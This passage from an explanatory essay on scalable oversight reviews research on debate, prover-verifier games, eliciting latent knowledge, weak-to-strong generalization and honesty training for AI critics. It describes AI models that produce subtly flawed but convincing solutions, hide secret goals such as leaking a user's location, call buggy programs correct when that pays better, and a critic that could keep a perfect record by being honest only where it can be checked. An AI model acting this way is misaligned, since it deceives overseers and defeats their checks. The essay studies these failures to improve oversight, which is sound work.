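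This evidence is weaker than it looks. Answers survived in 1,226 cases, only 25 more than the authors had accepted without objecting. A judge that upheld every objection without reading it would have changed 25 of the 1,897 results. The ranking is therefore a poor test of whether a weak judge can recognise a false objection, the ability that matters most when critics might invent flaws.

The debates also made judging easier. Judges were told to treat a concession by the answerer as confirmation of the objection, so they could often reach the right verdict without following the mathematics. In one published example, the answerer admitted confusing two ways of measuring the size of an operator. GPT-3.5 explained that the objection was valid, then ruled it incorrect. A model trying to get a wrong answer past the judge would presumably not concede.

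### What survival establishes

Marro and colleagues emphasise that critique-resilience always depends on the critics, the verifier and the budget. If no one produces a valid witness, we know only that the answer survived scrutiny. Some of the surviving answers in their own results were wrong. They had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions, and it judged that the answers in 160 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong.

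Contradictions were most common in pairs that included GPT-3.5, at 15 to 18%. Among the four strongest models, they occurred in at most 0.4% of pairs. Marro and colleagues infer from this that fewer wrong answers will survive as critics improve. But this compares stronger and weaker answerers, and stronger ones make fewer mistakes to begin with. Also, two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so more errors could survive than these rates suggest.

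Giving the verifier more time can change the verdict in either direction. Suppose a correct proof takes an hour to check. A verifier with ten minutes should uphold an objection that the proof is too obscure, but one with two hours can check the proof and accept it. If a proof instead contains an error that takes an hour to confirm, a verifier with ten minutes will accept it unless a critic objects that it is too obscure, while one with two hours will reject it.

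Marro and colleagues don't report how many of the upheld claims were about obscurity, so their experiment can't show how much correct work this part of the rule discarded.

### Training models to be easy to check

A policy that loses points for uncheckable work has a reason to write work that people can check. Researchers have tried to teach this directly with prover-verifier games, in which a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried it at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers:

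1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns points for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.
3. A fresh verifier trains on solutions from every round so far, including the sneaky ones, and the process repeats.

To see whether people benefited too, the team gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. A model trained only to get the right answer began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When training used the game, contractors became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and ended up about as accurate as they had been on the original model's solutions.

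Training with the game made the model less accurate than training only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the difference at about 20 percentage points, with the model trained with the game solving 60% of the problems and the one trained only for correctness solving 80%. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

Part of the tax may arise because the prover's solution was both its working and its explanation, so the prover had to reason in a form that the verifier could follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system with small models. Their solver got 57.0% of problems right, and a translator that rewrote its solutions got 56.9%, while a model trained with the ordinary game got 22.3%.

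The tax almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also note that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its model couldn't do rough working before writing its proof. A translator can succeed only if a checkable explanation exists. School problems nearly always have one, but an expert judgement based on years of experience may not.

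### Learning to look checkable

The same training can produce convincing errors. The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were correct except for one subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. Contractors caught fewer of these flaws as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design problems.

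In another version, they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as RLHF rewards a model for approval. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right, then trained a new verifier on the results. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, and some withstood a whole training run. But this improvement depended on knowing which solutions were wrong. When people can't confirm the flaws, they can't label the examples the verifier would need to learn to resist them.

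Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to be clear where answers are known will stay clear elsewhere. They used only one set of problems, so they couldn't test this.

Some systems apply the reversed rule each time a model gives an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier work by Amit and colleagues on "self-proving" models, which must prove that each answer is right to a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier must reject wrong answers from any prover. This guarantee is possible only for tasks where someone can write down the checking procedure. *Trust but Verify* (2026) instead uses ordinary language models as the prover and verifier. They discuss an answer, and the system uses their exchange to decide whether to report the answer or abstain. This works on a wider range of questions but lacks the formal guarantees of interactive proofs.

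### When the price is worth paying

Let $q$ be the share of uncheckable outputs that are flawed, $h$ the harm that a flawed one does and $b$ the benefit of a sound one. Rejecting all of them is worthwhile if

$$qh > (1 - q)b$$

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the evaluator couldn't settle 300, of which 100 were flawed and 200 sound. Rejecting all 300 is worthwhile if a flawed output does more than twice as much harm as a sound one does good. This is easily true of code that controls a power station and probably false of holiday suggestions. But nobody can measure $q$ directly, because it concerns outputs that nobody can check.

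A developer may also weigh the benefits and harms differently from everyone else. One that keeps all 300 uncheckable outputs has 600 sound outputs in total, 50% more than a rival that follows the strict rule. If the harm from the 100 flawed ones appears years later or falls on other people, keeping them looks worthwhile to the developer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't sacrifice significant performance for the sake of alignment. A strict rule would therefore be easier to sustain if all competitors had to follow it.

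Rejecting work that can't be checked loses the least when a checkable substitute is available. A company can choose a program its engineers understand, even if it runs a little slower, or one that comes with a machine-checked proof. Rejected work can also be useful. A mathematician can refuse to accept an obscure argument as a proof and still use its main idea to look for a clearer one.

Rejecting work that cannot be checked does much more harm where good judgements are hard to explain. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments that are short or robust enough to verify through debate. In Leike's drug example, a strict rule against approving what cannot be checked would stop the drug that damages the liver after twenty years. It would also stop every safe new drug, because nobody could show that any of them was safe for that long, and some patients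 would die waiting.

The rule protects people only if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to do something that is hard to undo. If a developer demanded proof of warnings as well as plans, it could dismiss the critic's warning about the liver because nobody can check it.

Releasing a powerful AI system is such a case. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely put an advanced system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty. Judging how much these substitutes reveal about the real system is one of the hard-to-supervise tasks described earlier, so a strict rule would block the release. A delay may well be justified if the harm could be catastrophic, but a developer with competitors close behind has strong reasons to accept the judgement anyway.

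## Trusting a critic beyond what people can check

A developer who rejects everything that evaluators can't check discards a lot of good work. The developer could instead train a critic on flaws that people can confirm, then rely on it for flaws they can't. If a critic has been right about thousands of drugs whose faults showed up in the laboratory, perhaps people should listen to its warnings about a drug's effects in twenty years.

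This works only if training has taught the critic to report whatever it identifies as a flaw. If it has instead learned to report whatever an evaluator would accept, it will do just as well on flaws people can confirm but won't help with those they can't.

### Why the training data can't separate them

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond while a person watches through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and the system would correctly predict that the camera will still show what looks like a diamond. To predict this, the system must in some sense have worked out that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to train it to report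 this.

The obvious method is to train the system to answer questions about simple situations, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways of answering that it might learn. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out in terms people understand. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in simple situations, because people's conclusions there are correct.

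The same goes for critics. Call one that says what it takes to be flawed a reporting critic, and one that says what evaluators would accept a predicting critic. Suppose both review drug designs, and both have worked out everything that is wrong with each design:

| Drug design | Could evaluators confirm a flaw? | Reporting critic | Predicting critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A units error makes the dose ten times too high | Yes, by redoing the sum | Objects | Objects |
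| The drug breaks down in stomach acid | Yes, with a laboratory test | Objects | Objects |
| The drug is sound | There is none | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| The drug damages the liver after twenty years | No | Objects | Stays silent |

If the training data contains only designs like the first three, both critics get perfect scores, however many designs it includes. The developer can find out which critic training has produced only if a design like the fourth comes along and someone eventually confirms the flaw.

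Mistakes in the data make the problem worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, evaluators would label the 100 with only unconfirmable flaws as sound. Training on the full set would favour a predicting critic, which would match all 100 of those labels, over a reporting critic, which would disagree with them. The developer can't remove the 100 because nobody knows which they are. Training only on outputs simple enough to check completely would avoid most of these mistakes, but the critic would learn from work quite unlike the work it has to judge later.

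Planted flaws can test a critic on errors the evaluator would miss, because the planter knows the answer, but they may not test it on errors no human could recognize. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate a vault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the correct label. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred known software weaknesses, and the observer doesn't think of that one. A system that predicts the observer's conclusion will get this case wrong. But training might then produce a system that predicts what a person would conclude after considering all hundred. That system would pass the test and still fail to report an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

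Using AI to teach people more physics before they label the data has the same weakness at a higher level, because a system could learn to predict what the better-informed people would conclude. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that teaching could always keep up with what a model learns, since explaining it may take far more computation than training the model did. A predicting critic trained this way would still be worth having, because it could raise every flaw that well-taught evaluators can confirm, but it would not raise flaws they cannot confirm.

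Christiano and colleagues reject any training method for which they can think of one plausible failure. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a predicting critic, but not how likely that is. They find it plausible that the honest answer is also the natural one, since the system has already worked out what is going on and only needs to put it into words, but making this happen reliably is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward systems whose answers vary more with their internal state. A system could satisfy that by using its internal state as a source of randomness to pick among the explanations that a person would find possible.

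### Strong models trained by weak ones

Whether a model copies its supervisor or outdoes it is partly a question for experiments. The best-known early ones are by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a much larger model on the small one's labels, errors included, and measured how much of the larger model's ability came through:

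$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels} - \text{accuracy of weak model}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{accuracy of weak model}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on true labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels, then training on the small model's labels recovers half of the gap between 60% and 80%. If the large model only imitated the small one, it would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

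On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it was trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted those labels. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. But on the task of predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the supervisor was much weaker, the students' accuracy often rose and then fell during training as they began to learn its mistakes.

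The preference task is the closest of these to training a critic on what evaluators accept, so its poor result matters most here. Burns and colleagues also warn that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiments than in future. A large model trained on human writing can probably predict very well what people believe, but it may not have learned to predict how a small model errs. Their experiments also tested only things people already knew, which the large models had therefore encountered in their training data.

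Scores on this measure have since improved greatly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap after working for seven days with two small Qwen models, and that the agents reached 97% after five more days. The agents could use an evaluation server to pursue whatever scored best. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results then disappeared in production. A method chosen because it scores well against known answers may not carry over to another model, let alone to questions whose answers nobody knows.

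### From easy cases to hard ones

Burns and colleagues gave the student labels that were often wrong. Training critics on confirmable flaws would instead use labels that are meant to be right but cover only the easier cases. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One of their methods was to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, where the truth is obvious, and then use it to judge harder material. They compared it with methods that use no labels.

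When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, the answers from the probe and nearly every other method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on school mathematics problems when the researchers added a note saying that some character agreed with one of the two solutions. This is a small version of the predicting critic's error, since the methods were picking up what somebody believed. Their confidence was also about as high on political opinions, which have no right answer, as on the mathematics.

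The probe did do well at one safety task, ranking harmless computer scripts above malicious ones. It ranked a random pair correctly 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues used fairly old models that gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and they didn't try retraining the models themselves, an approach that might work better. Their more lasting point is that such failures can go unnoticed. They knew the probe had learned the wrong thing because they had the right answers.

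Training a model to be honest has produced a more hopeful result. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange the model gave an answer, which was wrong half the time, and then said truthfully whether it was right. The researchers tested the model on long tasks, with instructions to pursue a secret goal, such as sharing the user's location with an outsider, and to keep that goal confidential. Then they asked whether it had a hidden objective.

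The original model always denied having a secret goal. The retrained model almost always admitted its goal, and falsely confessed at most 1% of the time when it had none. An AI monitor that read the transcripts detected almost none of the goals, so a model that had learned to say what an outside observer would believe would have denied having one. This experiment therefore does distinguish reporting a goal from predicting an observer's belief, and it shows that the retrained model reported its goal.

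However, the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model could admit it by doing little more than repeating a sentence. A critic's reasons for expecting liver damage, by contrast, may never have been put into words. Retraining also reduced the model's general compliance with instructions from 72% to 61%, so some of the confessions may have resulted from disobedience. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause.

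In a variation on the experiment that bears directly on how to train critics, Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that the model consistently and confidently got wrong. Training it to call its favourite wrong answer false removed most of the honesty on the later tasks, while training it to stand by that answer brought much of the honesty back. The match between what the model said and what it believed carried over more than the accuracy of what it said.

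If this holds for critics, labels that contradict the critic's beliefs do harm beyond the cases they cover. Evaluators who mark deeply flawed work as sound would teach a well-informed critic to say what it doesn't believe. A developer might reduce the damage by asking the critic for its opinion before training and leaving out outputs where it disagrees with the evaluators. But that would also leave out the cases where the critic is wrong and needs correcting.

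### When saying "correct" pays better

The rewards can also push a critic to leave flaws unreported. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to review programs, some of which had bugs. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a computer could check. It could also answer "correct" and earn a fixed reward without any check. Suppose a confirmed bug earns 1 point, "correct" earns 0.8, and the model's failing inputs work 60% of the time. Reporting a bug then earns 0.6 on average, so the model does better by calling buggy programs correct.

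More generally, let $p$ be the chance that a bug report passes the check, $r$ its reward and $b$ the payment for "correct". Training favours honest reports once it has settled down if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Honesty did not end in collapse in any of their seven set-ups when this ratio started above 1. When models reviewed programs at a ratio of 1.25, though, honesty first fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Honesty usually collapsed when the ratio started below 1, but in some runs that started just below 1, the model learned to write better reports quickly enough to prevent this. If nobody can confirm an output's only flaw, $p$ is zero for that output, and no reward for confirmed bugs can make an honest report worthwhile. Raising the reward anyway can lead models to report bugs that don't exist. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the sound programs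 buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested ten models that had stopped being honest on a related logic task, in which the model says whether a conclusion follows from some rules. They used a probe fitted to the model before this training. Given one conclusion that followed and one that didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the distinction internally even though they had stopped reporting it.

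This suggests that people could sometimes recover what a critic has learned not to say. But training also shifted the probe's scores, so at its original cut-off it classified 55 to 98% of the false conclusions as true. Correcting the cut-off requires examples with known answers. The task was no harder after training than before, and the models were small, so the experiment provides little evidence about flaws beyond human understanding.

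None of these studies trained a critic on flaws that one group of people could confirm and then tested its critiques on flaws that only a better-informed group could confirm. The sandwiching designs described earlier make such an experiment feasible, and it would test the proposal much more directly.

### The missing test

Bowkis and colleagues treat generalisation, along with scalable oversight, as one of the two main candidates for getting AI systems to do hard-to-supervise research well. They distinguish the "true task" from a "training proxy" that is easier to score. If the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, a proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts those results well may have learned a lot about what makes models behave honestly, or it may have learned only what those tests measure, in which case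 the training is no better than the tests.

The developer used a proxy because nobody can score the true task, so they can't measure directly whether the critic has generalised to it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either come to understand generalisation well enough to predict it or get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps through debate or a similar method. But if debate can't expose a flaw because the judge lacks a concept, researchers can't use it to check whether a critic has generalised to that flaw.

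Some people hope that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will be enough. They point out that models already write well although nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably recognise good writing, so models had useful feedback on it all along. This reply seems right, so support for the hope would have to come from models performing well on tasks where the feedback would have been wrong.

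### A verdict without a reason

A critic might tell that something is wrong without being able to explain it, as the discriminator-critique gap on summaries suggested. One variant of the proposal therefore drops the explanation and relies on a discriminator's verdict. Christiano and colleagues note that this could be enough in the vault example. If the system answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, people can refuse the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

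This removes one of the three steps at which critiques fail, where the critic has to put the flaw into words. But a discriminator trained on people's labels can still learn to predict those labels rather than detect flaws, just as a critic can learn to predict which critiques people will accept. The table of drug designs would look the same if "flawed" and "sound" replaced objections and silence.

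When a discriminator gives only a verdict, people also lose most of their means of noticing that it was made for a bad reason. Suppose two discriminators reject a drug, one because it predicts liver damage and the other because the report is written like reports of drugs that failed. If the discriminators had to give reasons, evaluators could set up long-term liver tests in response to the first and dismiss the second at once. Without reasons, evaluators don't know what to test and the drug's designers don't know what to change.

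Right-or-wrong labels may also be poor training data. *Critique to Verify* (2025) argues that such labels alone don't let a model learn why a solution is wrong, so it trains its verifier on written critiques. A discriminator that has learned a shortcut, such as judging by political leaning instead of truth, shows no sign of it until the shortcut fails.

How reliable a discriminator needs to be depends on what people use its verdict for. If two drugs look equally promising, a discriminator that is slightly better than chance is a sensible way to choose between them. But approving a drug for millions of patients because a discriminator found nothing wrong would require it to be very reliable on the very flaws nobody has tested it on. A sensible middle course is to ask the critic where the flaw is, even when it can't explain it. "Something is wrong with the effect on the liver" is still unconfirmed,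 but people would know where to look.

### Agreement between critics

If nobody can check a critic's warning, several critics trained separately might at least check each other, provided they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI judges do, using pairs of answers for which they had trusted labels. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel contains about as much information as

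$$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges built from five openly available models, $\rho$ was about 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5.

Better judges made more similar errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

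Critics may also make the same errors as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark wrong answers as right when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. If all current models misunderstand something, every critic could therefore miss the flaws that result.

Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models used as judges gave only as much information as 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8. The addition may not help find deep flaws, because the weaker models are the least likely to know about them. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share, but this can't reveal a mistake that whoever supplied the trusted answers also made.

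The most worrying shared error comes from training. Five predicting critics, built by five companies with different data, would all leave the liver out of their critiques because they all learned what human evaluators accept. People could learn a lot about evaluators from that agreement, but nothing about the drug. Disagreement is more useful because it shows people which question to investigate.

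### Waiting for flaws to become confirmable

A critic's record can eventually include flaws that nobody could confirm when it raised them. Developers could have the critic give a probability with each such warning, store the warnings, and wait for trials, proofs or accidents to settle some of them. A critic is well calibrated if about 70% of the warnings it gave a 70% chance turn out to be right. Developers would also need to record the flaws it failed to mention, because a critic that predicts which flaws people will confirm would show this mainly by leaving out the others.

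This is the best of these checks because it tests the critic on flaws that people could not confirm at the time, but it is slow. Suppose that after five years, 40 of the warnings that the critic gave a 70% chance of being right have been settled, and 28 of them, or 70%, were right. A critic that was right only 60% of the time would still get at least 28 right about one time in eight.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest saving time by using research problems that people finished after a model's training data ends, so the results are known but aren't in that data. There are more such problems for older models, but those models are less capable. A critic could review papers whose errors came to light only after its training. If it named errors that specialists at the time had heard about and rejected, that would be evidence that it can find errors evaluators wouldn't accept.

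The flaws that later events confirm or rule out are still a biased sample. A side effect that appears after three years enters the record long before one that takes twenty, and some judgements are never tested by an outcome. Training on this record would also bring back the original problem, because a critic could learn to predict what people will eventually confirm instead of what they can confirm now. On every case in the record, it would match a critic that reports the flaws it finds, and the two would differ only on flaws that never come to light.

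A dishonest critic could exploit the same gap. If it can tell which of its warnings people will be able to check, it can keep a perfect record by being accurate in those, no matter what it says in the rest.
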